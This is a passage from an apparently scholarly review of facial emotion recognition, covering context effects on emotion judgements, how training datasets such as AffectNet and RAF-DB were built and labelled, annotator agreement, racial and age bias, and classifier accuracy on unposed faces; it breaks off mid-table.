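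Aviezer, Trope and Todorov used pictures of real events rather than photographs of actors in *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012). Some showed professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. People who saw only the bodies could tell the good moments from the bad ones, but people who saw only the faces could not. The researchers then swapped the heads. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), viewers tended to call the feeling negative when a winner's face was on a loser's body, and positive when a loser's face was on a winner's body.

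Viewers also believed they were seeing the emotion in the face. An annotator can therefore sincerely label a face with an emotion inferred from the fists below it. If annotators see the whole photograph but the software receives only the cropped face, the label may depend on information the software lacks.

FORRT's *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat parts of this work. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues confirmed that people rate winning bodies as more positive than losing ones. In 2026 Pillaud and colleagues found the same effect on pleasantness ratings across five experiments, but only partly confirmed the results on other tasks. The finding that bodies are informative at intense moments therefore looks sound, but it comes from still images, so it doesn't show whether people could tell winning faces from losing ones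 in a second or two of video.

Chen and Whitney (2019) blanked the face out of film clips. Peng, Kafkas and Lander (2026) write in their review of such work, *Faces and bodies in emotion recognition*, that viewers can rapidly follow the changing emotion of someone they can't see from the events around that person. Films give viewers more help than a meeting or a lesson would, though, because directors arrange events so that an audience will understand what a character feels. A film character also has no real feelings to check the viewers' answers against.

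### Do clear expressions resist context?

People who give the face special status in conveying emotion can reply that context matters only when a face is hard to read, and that experimenters create conflicts between face and context that people seldom meet, such as a disgusted face pasted onto a furious body.

Steward and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 752 results from 30 articles on how often observers chose the label that researchers had assigned to a face, a body or a scene. Agreement rose by 13 per cent on average when the added information matched and fell by 29 per cent when it conflicted. Experiments that use conflicting information therefore give a larger figure for the influence of context than situations in which face and body agree. Part of the difference arises because observers already agree about most of the standard photographs, so a matching body cannot raise agreement much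 further.

Adding a face changed judgements of a body or scene by 31 per cent on average, while adding a body or scene changed judgements of a face by only 14 per cent. But many of the faces in these experiments were exaggerated poses chosen because people agree about what they express. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how clear each image was on its own and whether the emotions matched. They conclude that the evidence does not support a special status for the face. A non-significant difference does not prove that faces and their surroundings have equal influence, and the researchers also found signs of publication bias, so the published effects may be too large.

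The idea that clear expressions resist context got mixed support. When the face and its context showed the same emotion, a clearer body or scene had more influence on judgements of the face. When the emotions conflicted, relative clarity made no detectable difference, although that is where a clear face should resist context. Individual experiments give the idea more support. Peng and colleagues cite several in which the body mattered more as the face became less clear, and one in which visible tears reduced the influence of posture, scenery and written stories. They also report that observers combine a face and a body less readily when the two are badly aligned or out of sync, so crude composites might understate the effect of context.

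In the 1910s the Russian film-maker Lev Kuleshov reportedly cut the same shot of an expressionless actor together with a dead woman, a bowl of soup and a girl playing, and audiences saw grief, hunger and joy in his face. The film is lost, and attempts to reproduce the effect have had conflicting results. The most recent test, *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization* (Szaszkó and Loebus, 2026), also used neutral faces. In it, 32 psychology students saw pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs, each followed by a short video of a neutral face. They rated how positive the face was on a scale from 1 to 7 and chose an emotion for it from five options, including "neutral".

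The faces scored 3.98 after pleasant pictures and 3.87 after unpleasant ones, a consistent but tiny difference. The pictures had no detectable effect on which emotion the students chose. The design made it hard to connect the pictures with the faces, because the students rated each picture before the face appeared, the faces looked straight into the camera and the instructions didn't suggest that the two were related. Szaszkó and Loebus describe the study as a test of the effect's limits. The result suggests that an unrelated picture doesn't make a plainly neutral face look sad, which fits the view that people use context when they think it is about the person they are looking at.

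The reply is therefore partly right. Tears are hard to override, and artificial conflicts make context look stronger than it is when face and surroundings agree. But clear expressions are much less common outside the photographs. Ambadar and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which observers identified about 80 per cent of posed expressions but only about 26 per cent of spontaneous ones. The students with the web form also show that face and situation can conflict without any photo editing.

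### What a better view of the face can settle

Some expressions are ambiguous because they are viewed too briefly. Video can show whether the eyes dropped before a smile and how quickly the smile faded, which a single frame cannot, and software can measure these movements more finely than people do. An embarrassed smile that looks "happy" in a snapshot may be distinguishable from an amused one in six seconds of video. Better cameras and software that tracks movement should reduce such errors.

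Knowing the person helps too. When Hoque and colleagues plotted the strength of the students' smiles over time, some students smiled much more strongly when delighted than when frustrated. The pattern disappeared when the researchers averaged these students with the rest.

In other cases, the same movement goes with different feelings. One of the eight students whose smiles the researchers plotted smiled in much the same way whether frustrated or delighted. If that holds for the whole face, a sharper recording would not help tell the two feelings apart. An observer would have to know that the form had just rejected the student's answer for the third time. Context can also be needed to identify the reason behind a feeling. A polite smile at a customer and a polite smile at an insult may be identical, and an employer who wants to know whether a worker is unhappy needs to know which one it was.

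The situation alone does not settle what an expression means either, because people react differently to the same event. Three of the 27 students worked out that the form was faulty on purpose, and Hoque and colleagues discarded their frustration clips. Two others were so annoyed that they did not want to tell the camera a funny story afterwards. Labelling all 27 students "frustrated" because of the form would have been a reasonable guess, but the researchers still had to ask each student how frustrated they were.

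## What the training datasets contain

Most category classifiers learn from faces labeled with the expression the person was asked to make, what annotators thought they saw, or the search term used to find the image, depending on the dataset. These datasets don't record what the people in them felt.

### Studio poses

The first widely used datasets came from laboratories. In 1996 Michael Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba made the JAFFE dataset with ten Japanese women who volunteered at Kyushu University. Each woman looked at her reflection in a half-silvered plastic pane, posed three or four versions of each basic expression and a neutral face, and took the pictures herself with a remote shutter. Her only prompt for each expression was a Japanese noun, and nobody coached her on which muscles to move. Sixty other Japanese women then rated the images on a five-point scale for each of the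 six emotion nouns.

The poses did not always look like the emotion requested. Lyons reports in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* that the raters' top word matched the request for every happy pose and for 97 per cent of the sad and surprised ones, but for only 25 per cent of the fear poses, where guessing would give 17 per cent. Raters more often saw surprise or disgust in the fear poses. In a later study, 82 per cent of Japanese participants but only 34 per cent of Americans called one of the anger poses angry. The file names record the requested emotion, so a developer who uses them as labels trains the network to call many faces that look surprised or disgusted "fear".

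The Cohn-Kanade database, released in 2000, had the same problem on a larger scale. *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (2010) acknowledges that the original emotion labels "refer to what was requested". The new version revised the labels and added some unposed smiles. It has 593 image sequences from 123 people, according to *Research on facial expression recognition based on Multimodal data fusion* (2021). The revision addressed whether the labels matched the faces, but most of the people were still posing.

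### Film clips

Studio pictures have even lighting and faces turned to the camera, which real settings seldom provide. Films offer more variety. The AFEW dataset has 1,809 clips from 54 films. Its makers found the clips with software that searched the films' subtitles, and two annotators labeled each clip.

*DFEW* (Jiang, Zong and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger collection of clips from more than 1,500 films. The researchers hired dozens of students to cut out clips that showed one of the six basic expressions or a neutral face. No student could take more than 20 clips from a film, and students earned a bonus for finding rare expressions such as disgust or fear. Ten annotators then gave each of the 16,372 clips one of these seven labels. A clip received a single final label only if at least seven annotators agreed, and 12,059 clips met that threshold.

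Jiang and colleagues defend the use of films, which they say "originate from and mimic our real life". Khan and Stinson object that actors have to make feelings clear to an audience, which encourages exaggeration. The term "in the wild" fairly describes the lighting and camera angles in these clips, but not the expressions.

Film clips are still standard training data. To classify expressions in video, the toolkit that Wu and colleagues released in November 2026 was trained on DFEW and two similar sets, FERV39k and MAFW, which mix films and television with online videos. MAFW also includes clips from DFEW and AFEW, so good results on DFEW and MAFW are not fully independent.

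### Searching the web for "angry"

Developers used search engines to collect still images. Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013) describe in *Challenges in Representation Learning* how two of them built the FER2013 dataset. They combined 184 emotion words such as "enraged" with words for gender, age or ethnicity, ran nearly 600 Google image searches and kept the first 1,000 results of each. People then removed pictures that did not match the search terms, and the team sorted the emotion words into seven categories. The finished dataset contains 35,887 greyscale images of 48 by 48 pixels.

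*AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) contains over a million faces, collected through 1,250 searches in six languages with phrases such as "furious young lady". Twelve annotators at the University of Denver labelled about 450,000 of them. *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild* (Li, Deng and Du, 2017) introduces RAF-DB, a set of 29,672 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, selected with words such as "giggle", "rage" and "terrified". About 40 people labelled each face, from a group of 315 students and university staff.

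Because the AffectNet annotators did not know which search had produced a picture, their labels show what emotion searches return:

| Search for | Results labelled with that emotion (%) | Results labelled happy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| Surprise | 16.0 | 30.4 |
| Sadness | 15.7 | 27.2 |
| Anger | 12.2 | 29.5 |
| Fear | 4.0 | 28.6 |
| Disgust | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| Contempt | 2.4 | 30.1 |

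In AffectNet, a search for anger returned more than twice as many happy faces as angry ones. *Facial Expression Recognition from World Wild Web*, an earlier study by the same group (Mollahosseini, Hassani and colleagues, 2016), had a higher share of angry faces, at 31 per cent. This may be because it kept only the first 200 results of each search, while AffectNet included results much further down the list.

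The team attributes the happy faces to people's preference for publishing cheerful pictures of themselves. The angry faces are often acted, probably because a photograph appears in a search for "angry face" only if somebody photographs an angry person, publishes the picture and puts the word "angry" near it. Few people do that with a friend in a rage. Stock photographers do something very similar for a living, since they sell pictures by keyword and can hire models to act out the keywords.

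The AffectNet team removed results from popular stock-photo sites, partly because the pictures were "posed unnaturally". This would miss stock photos that blogs or news sites had bought and published. FER2013's makers mention no such filter, and *Visual Saliency Maps Can Apply to Facial Expression Recognition* (2018) shows a watermarked face among that dataset's images, along with pictures that have nothing to do with faces.

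Nobody can ask the strangers in these pictures what they felt, which *RAF-AU Database* (2020) gives as the reason for relying on viewers' judgements. Datasets of unposed expressions are rare. *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025) found only four among those it compared, all recorded while participants watched videos.

### How few faces show fear, disgust or contempt

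The table gives the number of faces with each label in AffectNet and in the part of RAF-DB where each face has a single label. The RAF-DB figures, including neutral, are from *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019).

| Label | AffectNet | Share (%) | RAF-DB | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 146,198 | 45.8 | 5,957 | 38.8 |
| Neutral | 80,276 | 25.2 | 3,204 | 20.9 |
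| Sad | 29,487 | 9.2 | 2,460 | 16.0 |
| Angry | 28,130 | 8.8 | 867 | 5.7 |
| Surprised | 16,288 | 5.1 | 1,619 | 10.6 |
| Afraid | 8,191 | 2.6 | 355 | 2.3 |
| Disgusted | 5,264 | 1.7 | 877 | 5.7 |
| Contemptuous | 5,135 | 1.6 | no such label | |

Fear, disgust and contempt together make up under 6 per cent of the faces in AffectNet. RAF-DB has only 74 fearful faces for testing, so one face changes a program's score for fear by more than a percentage point. DFEW has only 146 clips with the single label "disgust", 1.2 per cent of the total.

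The share of each emotion in a dataset is a poor guide to how often people show it in daily life. Fear makes up 14 per cent of FER2013, over five times its share of AffectNet, though both sets came from web searches. A classifier learns these proportions as if they were the rates at which the expressions occur in life.

AffectNet's annotators could also choose "none" for faces that fitted none of the eight labels, such as faces that looked bored, confused, ashamed or focused. They chose it 35,322 times, nearly twice as often as fear, disgust and contempt combined. Training a network on the eight labels leaves these faces out.

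### How far annotators agree

Most AffectNet images were labelled by only one person, so their labels can't show disagreement. Two people labelled 36,000 of the images and chose the same category for 60.7 per cent of them. Agreement was highest for happy faces, at about 80 per cent, and was under 10 per cent for "none". When one annotator chose "none", the other chose "neutral" 23 per cent of the time and "anger" 17 per cent. "Anger" is the mistake to expect when the person in the image is only concentrating.

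Some agreement is luck, since two people who often say "happy" will sometimes coincide. Fleiss' kappa allows for this:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who chose the same word, and P_e is the proportion expected if they had chosen at random, using each word as often as it occurs in the data. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For AffectNet, the label counts give a P_e of about 0.19, so κ is roughly 0.5. Jiang and colleagues report 0.70 for all their film clips and 0.63 for those with a single label. These two figures appear to be swapped, because annotators agreed most on the single-label clips. Both are higher than AffectNet's, as expected, because students had picked the clips for their clear expressions.

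RAF-DB's figure looks far better. Li and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, of 0.966. But alpha rises with the number of raters. If r is the average correlation between two raters and n the number of raters, then

α = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With 40 raters, an alpha of 0.966 requires an average correlation between raters of only about 0.42. Their average rating is therefore very stable, although any two raters may often disagree.

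AffectNet's test set consists of the images that had two annotators. If the annotators disagreed and one of them had picked the emotion used in the search for the image, the team used that label. This settled 29.5 per cent of the disagreements. The team settled the rest by picking one of the two labels at random, so more than a quarter of the test images have a randomly picked label. Goodfellow tested people on FER2013 and found that they matched its labels 65 per cent of the time, give or take five points.

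### An audit of two web datasets

Khan and Stinson wanted to know how many of the faces in AffectNet and RAF-DB were posed. They drew 381 images at random from AffectNet's labelled faces and 380 from RAF-DB's single-label faces, enough for a margin of error of about five percentage points. They took equal numbers from each label because happy faces dominate both sets.

The criteria for separating spontaneous from posed expressions were different for smiles and for other expressions. A smile with parted lips counted as spontaneous if the cheeks were raised (AU6) and as posed if they were not. Any other face counted as posed if it belonged to a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, if the background was a single plain colour, or if the person looked straight at the camera in strong artificial light.

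By these criteria, 46.5 per cent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 per cent of the RAF-DB sample were posed. Khan and Stinson call these shares statistically significant compared with a dataset that has no posed images, but that is a very easy test to pass. The size of the shares matters more, and it depends on the criteria.

The smile criterion is the weakest, since raised cheeks mostly reflect how broad a smile is. It would count a grin for a holiday snapshot as spontaneous and a slight, unplanned smile at a colleague as posed. The other criteria probably miss more posed faces than they wrongly include. They would count an unknown actor in a furnished room, or a friend pulling a face in the garden, as spontaneous. Khan and Stinson did not test the criteria on pictures whose origin they knew, so the criteria could overcount or undercount posed faces overall.

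Because the samples were drawn evenly across labels, the percentages also do not describe the datasets as a whole. Happy faces were about an eighth of the AffectNet sample but are 46 per cent of the labelled faces. If 20 per cent of the happy faces in the sample were posed, the other labels would have to average 50 per cent to give 46.5 overall, and the share in the full dataset would be about 36 per cent. If 70 per cent of the happy faces were posed, it would be about 55 per cent. Even sampling is more useful for judging the rarer labels, which matter most for detecting anger or fear. Under any reasonable assumption, at least a large minority of these "in-the-wild" faces were posed.

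### Smiling faces with negative labels

In the second part of the audit, Khan and Stinson took two leading classifiers, one trained on each dataset, and ran them on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces that observers sorted into seven racial groups. They then drew up to 50 faces for each combination of group and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all, and checked which were smiling or neutral. The table covers the faces that the classifiers labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous.

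| Group, as observers saw it | Smiling (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4 | 32.7 |
| Latino | 29.8 | 42.7 |
| Black | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Indian | 35.2 | 53.9 |
| East Asian | 35.6 | 47.8 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7 | 41.6 |

The difference from white faces was statistically significant in every row except smiling Latino faces. Results for Middle Eastern faces were similar to those for white faces on smiles but not on neutral expressions, where the figure was 51.4 per cent. Khan and Stinson also sorted the faces by skin tone and found a larger discrepancy for darker skin.

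The researchers conclude that the classifiers were more likely to give a negative label to people who were not white, even when those people were smiling. The percentages do not quite show this, because they give the share of negatively labelled faces that were smiling, not the share of smiling faces that got a negative label. Suppose a classifier gives a negative label to 5 per cent of smiling faces and 50 per cent of the rest, whatever the person's race. In a group of 1,000 where 600 people smile, 30 of the 230 negative labels, or 13 per cent, go to smiling faces. In a group of 1,000 where 800 smile, it is 40 of 140, or 29 per cent. The second group looks worse off because more of its members smile, even though the classifier treats both groups alike. Comparing the share of smiling faces in each group that received a negative label would settle the matter.

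The results are still worrying. More than four in five of the negative labels on Black faces in the sample went to people who were smiling or neutral, as did 56 per cent of those on white faces.

Unbalanced data may be part of the cause. Only 4 per cent of the images that Khan and Stinson sampled from the two datasets showed people with the darkest skin tones, and Li and colleagues classed 77 per cent of the people in RAF-DB as Caucasian. Annotators may also have judged darker faces more harshly, as people do in some experiments. Khan and Stinson wanted to test the dataset labels for this but found too few dark-skinned people.

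### Why a model cannot test its own labels

In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). Better training data would not let such software name an emotion outside its list, because the list is set before the data is gathered.

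In *Labels and Emotions*, the historian of science Campolo points out that the format of Ekman's judgement studies suited machine learning well because it supplied both an input and a set of permitted answers. In 1992 Ekman and several computer scientists met to plan how to automate facial measurement, which took about an hour by hand for each minute of film. Campolo argues that researchers later treated a program's success at labelling as evidence that the labels matched something real.

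The emotion words shape the data at every stage. Developers search for faces that match the words, and annotators choose among the words. Developers then set aside clips without enough agreement or annotators they judge unreliable. Jiang and colleagues required seven votes for a label, which left 26 per cent of the DFEW clips without one agreed label. Li and colleagues estimated each annotator's reliability with an algorithm that starts from the majority vote, then dropped 30 of the 315 people. *MAFW* (2022) describes a similar procedure. Developers test the program on images from the same collection, so a high score shows that the program has learned how these annotators use the words. The score would be just as high if the words described people's feelings poorly, as long as the annotators used them consistently.

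Different annotators could have produced different "correct" answers. Most of the Trobriand adolescents in Crivelli's study saw the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat. If they had labelled the faces in AffectNet, a network could have learned to output "threat" for that face and scored well against their labels. Its accuracy could not show whether they or the Denver annotators were right.

JAFFE provides an early example of the confusion. A computer scientist trained a neural network on its pictures, compared the results with the human ratings, and concluded that the network had outdone people. Lyons calls the comparison misleading. The network had an advantage at guessing which pose was requested because it had learned from the requested poses, while the raters had not been told what expression each woman intended.

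In a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and several colleagues apply this argument to research on emotion itself. Some scientists had hoped that machine learning would settle whether emotions have universal expressions. The review examines studies from both sides of the dispute. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, it concludes that the models only reproduced the assumptions and examples their makers had built in. This applies to constructionist studies, which are on Barrett's side of the dispute, as much as to those based on basic emotion theory.

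A basic emotion theorist could reply that a model can still produce evidence if researchers compare its output with something the labels did not determine. Cowen's study of six million videos did this by comparing expressions with the occasions on which people made them. But raters still supplied the names for the expressions, so the study cannot show whether "triumph" or "anger" is the right name for a face.

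Barrett and her colleagues propose testing rival theories on the same varied data and taking voice, words and situation into account. A developer could start by keeping the clips that annotators disagree about and asking the people in them what they felt. That requires new recordings, because the people in pictures from a web search are strangers to the developer.

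## How category classifiers perform on unposed faces

A classifier's benchmark score is the share of test faces to which it gives the same label as the dataset. Scores are high on laboratory recordings. Georgiou and colleagues report a top score of 92.5 per cent for two such collections, MMI and Oulu-CASIA. Scores on faces from films and the web vary much more.

### Current scores

The table combines the highest scores in Georgiou and colleagues' June 2026 review with those of the toolkit Wu and colleagues released in November.

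| Test set | Material | Labels | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | Web photographs | 7 | 93.2 |
| FER+ (FER2013 with new labels from crowd workers) | Web photographs | 8 | 92.2 |
| AffectNet | Web photographs | 7 | 68.4 |
| DFEW | Film clips | 7 | 77.5 |
| MAFW | Film, television and online clips | 11 | 58.5 |
| FERV39k | Film, television and online clips | 7 | 54.1 |

The DFEW and MAFW scores belong to a program that also used the sound.

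Progress on RAF-DB has nearly stopped. The five best scores in the June review lie between 92.05 and 92.57 per cent. *SRE-FER* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.76 per cent in August by adding a module that examines four regions of the face separately. The last component added raised the score by 0.29 points, or nine of the 3,068 test photographs. Chance alone could move a score on a test of this size by about 0.9 points either way, which is more than the range of the five scores in the review.

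AffectNet scores are much lower. Georgiou and colleagues suggest that both the networks and the low agreement between AffectNet's annotators (60.7 per cent) now hold scores down. The ceiling is probably somewhat above 68 per cent, though. A perfect program that matched the label whenever the annotators agreed, and was given both of their labels when they disagreed, would score about 80 per cent. The AffectNet team usually picked one of the two labels at random, so the program would have to guess in the other 39.3 per cent of cases. It would be right about half the time, which adds 19.7 points to the 60.7.

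### Scores outside the training set

All but one of the 185 scores in Georgiou and colleagues' main tables come from programs trained and tested on the same collection of faces. An office camera records faces from outside these collections, so a test on faces from outside a program's training collection is a better guide to how it would perform in an office.

Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, ran such a test with three networks that had each held the best published score: POSTER++, DAN and DMUE. They trained each network three times, on AffectNet, on RAF-DB and on ExpW, a set of 91,793 web images, and tested every version on all three sets. These are the accuracy figures for POSTER++, in per cent:

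| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67 | 75 | 54 |
| RAF-DB | 49 | 92 | 52 |
| ExpW | 42 | 77 | 73 |

The drop is clearest down each column, which compares the networks on the same test set. Networks trained on other datasets score below the one trained on the dataset being tested, by 18 and 25 points on AffectNet, 15 and 17 on RAF-DB, and 19 and 21 on ExpW. Comparisons along a row can mislead because some test sets are easier. The network trained on AffectNet scores higher on RAF-DB than on AffectNet's own test set, because most RAF-DB test faces are happy or neutral, while AffectNet's test set has 500 faces for each label.

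The other two networks also did worse on datasets they weren't trained on. DAN fell from 76 per cent on RAF-DB to 37 on ExpW. Jamróz and colleagues' version of DMUE reached only 80 per cent on RAF-DB, where Song and colleagues list a published score of 89, so it may understate what the network can do. The POSTER++ results are more trustworthy because they match the published score. They are also close to the results for another network, S2D, in Georgiou and colleagues' review. S2D scored 92 per cent on RAF-DB when trained there and 76 when trained on AffectNet. On AffectNet, it scored 66 per cent when trained there and 48 when trained on RAF-DB.

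Training on several collections does not always prevent the drop. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) reports on a network trained on three of four web datasets and tested on the fourth. With AffectNet left out, the network scored 57.0 per cent on new images from the other three sets and 45.9 per cent on AffectNet. With ExpW left out, accuracy fell from 59.0 to 44.0 per cent. It did not fall with RAF-DB left out, and with FER2013 left out it rose from 54.1 to 71.2 per cent. The last figure is hard to believe, since people matched FER2013's labels only about 65 per cent of the time.

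### Why the scores drop

Different annotators use emotion labels differently. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for a given emotion varies from one dataset to another. When they ran a POSTER++ model trained on RAF-DB on AffectNet, it often confused surprise with fear. The model trained on ExpW labelled too many faces neutral, probably because ExpW contains so many neutral faces.

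Networks also learn what a collection's pictures look like. *Faces of Fairness* reports that a network trained to identify which dataset an image came from could usually tell FER2013, ExpW and AffectNet apart. FER2013 is easy to spot because its images are small and grey. That the network could also tell ExpW from AffectNet is more revealing, since both consist of ordinary colour photographs from the web. They may differ in lighting, resolution, compression or cropping, which are all unrelated to emotion.

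Changing only how a photograph is cropped can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five freely available classifiers on the FACES database, 2,052 studio photographs in which 171 adults pose five emotions and a neutral face. Wang first cropped each face tightly, then repeated the test on the same photographs with a margin of 30 per cent around the face. For the three classifiers trained on RAF-DB, accuracy on young adults fell by 26, 34 and 44 points, and two of them no longer recognised any happy faces. The accuracy of the two trained on AffectNet changed by only about five points.

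Developers can therefore fix part of the drop by cropping new faces the same way as the training images. The differences in labelling are harder to fix, because nobody can say which collection's use of "fear" is right for an office.

### How a classifier can ignore rare expressions and look accurate

Accuracy is the share of all faces that a program labels correctly. When most of the faces are happy or neutral, a program can score well without ever recognising fear. Researchers therefore also calculate two figures for each label. Recall is the share of the faces with that label that the program finds. Precision is the share of the program's uses of the label that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

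F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-averaged F1 (macro-F1) is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so fear counts as much as happiness even when there are few fearful faces.

Suppose two programs label the same 1,000 faces. Program A never uses the labels "fear" and "disgust", while Program B uses them and sometimes gets them wrong.

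| Label | Faces | A: correct | A: F1 (%) | B: correct | B: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 500 | 480 | 94 | 440 | 91 |
| Neutral | 400 | 380 | 86 | 340 | 85 |
| Fear | 50 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 61 |
| Disgust | 50 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 61 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 45 (macro) | 850 | 74 (macro) |

Program B labels 65 faces as fearful, and 35 of those labels are correct, a precision of 54 per cent. There are 50 fearful faces in total, so its recall is 70 per cent. Together these give an F1 of 61 per cent. Program A is slightly more accurate overall, at 86 per cent to B's 85, but B has a much higher macro-F1.

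Real classifiers show the same pattern in a milder form. When Jamróz and colleagues trained and tested POSTER++ on ExpW, it had an accuracy of 73 per cent and a macro-F1 of 50 per cent. On RAF-DB, the figures were 92 and 87 per cent. When they trained it on ExpW and tested it on AffectNet, it had a macro-F1 of 36 per cent.

### Fear, disgust and contempt

Wu and colleagues report F1 scores for every label on five test sets. The table shows these scores, in per cent, for the network with the highest average accuracy. SFEW contains still frames from films, and Aff-Wild2 contains videos of 455 people in uncontrolled settings.

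| Test set | Happy | Angry | Afraid | Disgusted | Contemptuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 74 | 60 | 68 | 61 | 63 |
| RAF-DB | 98 | 91 | 74 | 85 | no such label |
| FER+ | 97 | 91 | 72 | 71 | 74 |
| SFEW | 81 | 70 | 46 | 19 | no such label |
| Aff-Wild2 | 70 | 28 | 6 | 7 | no such label |

On AffectNet, the network scores higher on fear than on neutral faces (56 per cent), partly because the test set has as many fearful faces as happy ones. Fear is rare in Aff-Wild2, which lowers precision, as in the office example.

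The network's accuracy on Aff-Wild2 was 71 per cent, but it scored only 6 per cent for fear. The low scores also vary a lot between networks. Another network in the same toolkit reached 37 per cent for disgust on Aff-Wild2, while the remaining five scored between 2 and 4. A developer who read only the best figure would overestimate how well these networks perform.

Classifiers also struggle with video. Wu and colleagues tested five video networks on the film clips in DFEW. All five recognised more than 92 per cent of the happy clips but only 18 to 34 per cent of the disgusted ones, and they labelled between a third and a half of the disgusted clips neutral. They labelled 21 to 31 per cent of the fearful clips surprised. On MAFW, one of the networks misclassified every clip of contempt.

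People in the judgement studies confused fear with surprise too, so this is unlikely to be only a fault of the software.

### Three remedies and their limit

Developers usually blame the shortage of examples and try to make the rare labels count for more. With reweighting, a mistake on a rare label costs the network more during training. A common formula sets the weight of label k to

w_k = N / (K·n_k)

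where N is the number of training faces, K the number of labels and n_k the number of faces with label k. In the collection of 1,000 faces above, the weight is 0.5 for happy faces and 5 for fearful ones, so a mistake on a fearful face costs ten times as much. *AffectFlow-DINO* (2026) reports mixed results with such weights. F1 for disgust rose from 11.8 to 39.0 per cent and for surprise from 2.8 to 12.8, but fear scored 0.3 per cent with the weights in place.

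Resampling changes how often the network sees each label. Oversampling repeats faces with rare labels, and undersampling leaves out some with common ones. *MotivNet* (2025) used 3,803 AffectNet images for each of seven labels, or 26,621 in total, and discarded over 90 per cent of the labelled faces. Wu and colleagues oversampled rare labels and small datasets, but the score for fear was still 6 per cent.

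Developers can also use software to generate synthetic faces with a given expression, which adds variety in age, lighting and head position. But for fear, the software is trained on the same few fearful faces the developers already had, many of which show actors, so it tends to produce more faces like those.

These remedies help when a network has learned too little about a distinguishable expression, as seems to have happened with disgust. They cannot separate expressions that produce the same features in the network. Suppose 1,000 wide-eyed faces produce identical features, and annotators labelled 900 of them "surprise" and 100 "fear". Without weights, the network labels them all "surprise" and is right 900 times. If a mistake on fear counts ten times as much, the network labels them all "fear", which finds every fearful face but is wrong about the other 900.

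Huynh, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *The Circumplex Degeneracy Behind the Rare-Class Limit in Affect Recognition*, mapped each label in Aff-Wild2 by the average pleasantness and activation that annotators had given its faces. Anger and fear almost coincided, at 0.054 apart, while anger and happiness, the two labels furthest apart, were separated by 1.142. The basic training setup already included oversampling. Using a training method that favours rare labels then raised F1 for anger from 9.6 to 12.0 per cent but lowered it for fear from 11.3 to 8.1, which looks more like a trade-off than an improvement.

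Huynh and colleagues next raised the penalty for confusing two labels whose facial muscle movements differ. Anger usually lowers the brows and fear raises them, so the higher penalty should have helped the classifier tell them apart. Instead, F1 for anger fell from 10.7 to 7.8 per cent. They conclude that a penalty "cannot create separability the features lack" and that progress requires networks that extract better features.

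These experiments can't show whether the network misses a real difference between the faces or whether there is none. Posed anger and fear differ plainly in the brows, but when an angry person doesn't scowl, the network doesn't have that difference to detect. Researchers could check by showing annotators the same cropped frames without sound or surroundings. If the annotators could tell anger from fear, a better network could too.

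Balanced training also makes the network score faces as if fear were as common as happiness, so a developer has to correct the scores for the true base rate afterwards, and much of the gain in recall then disappears.

### Tests of commercial and ready-made software

Companies seldom publish benchmark scores, so the evidence on their products comes mostly from outside researchers. Damien Dupré, Eva Krumhuber and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2020. They gave 937 videos of posed and spontaneous expressions to eight commercial classifiers and to human viewers. The viewers chose the expected emotion 72 per cent of the time, while the products did so between 48 and 62 per cent of the time. The two best products came close to the viewers on posed expressions, but all eight did worse on spontaneous ones.

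In 2021 Krumhuber and colleagues compared one classifier with people on clips from many databases. The software did better than people on posed expressions that matched the textbook patterns, and about as well as people on spontaneous ones. Both did worse on the spontaneous clips, so classifiers' poor scores on unposed faces come partly from a difficulty that people also have when they see only the face.

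In 2018, Lauren Rhue tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's, for racial bias by running portraits of professional basketball players through them. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even after she accounted for how much each player was smiling. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. The players' actual feelings were unknown, but a difference between groups with similar smiles is a problem regardless.

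These products have changed since, so the figures are out of date, but newer tests of open software find some of the same weaknesses. Wang reports that all five classifiers were 12 to 15 points less accurate on adults aged 69 to 80 than on young adults, while human raters were about nine points less accurate. The two classifiers trained on AffectNet recognised over 90 per cent of young people's neutral faces but only about 30 per cent of older people's, and they classified 62 per cent of the older neutral faces as sad or angry. A care home that used such software would get regular reports of distress about residents who were sitting quietly. Wang also cites a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues in which four commercial systems did worst on older adults.

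Wu and colleagues tested free toolkits as a user would run them, without further training. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with their own toolkit in the last column.

| Test set | DeepFace | OpenFace 3.0 | LibreFace 2.0 | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
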